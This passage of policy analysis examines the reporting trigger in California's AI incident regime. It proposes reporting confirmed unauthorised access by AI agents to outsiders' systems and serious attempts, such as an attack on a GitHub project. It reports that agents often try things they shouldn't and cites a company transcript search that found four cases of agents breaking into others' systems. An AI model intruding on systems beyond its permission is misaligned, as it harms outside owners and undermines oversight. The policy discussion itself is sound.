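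The weak point of California's system for generating evidence is its reporting trigger, which did not cover any of the incidents from which governments learned most in 2026. A better trigger would be an agent's confirmed unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whether or not it caused injury. A separate trigger would cover serious attempts, such as the attack on the GitHub project. Anthropic's experience suggests that regulators could manage the number of reports, even though agents often try things they shouldn't. The company's wider search of old transcripts found only four incidents in which an agent had broken into someone else's systems.
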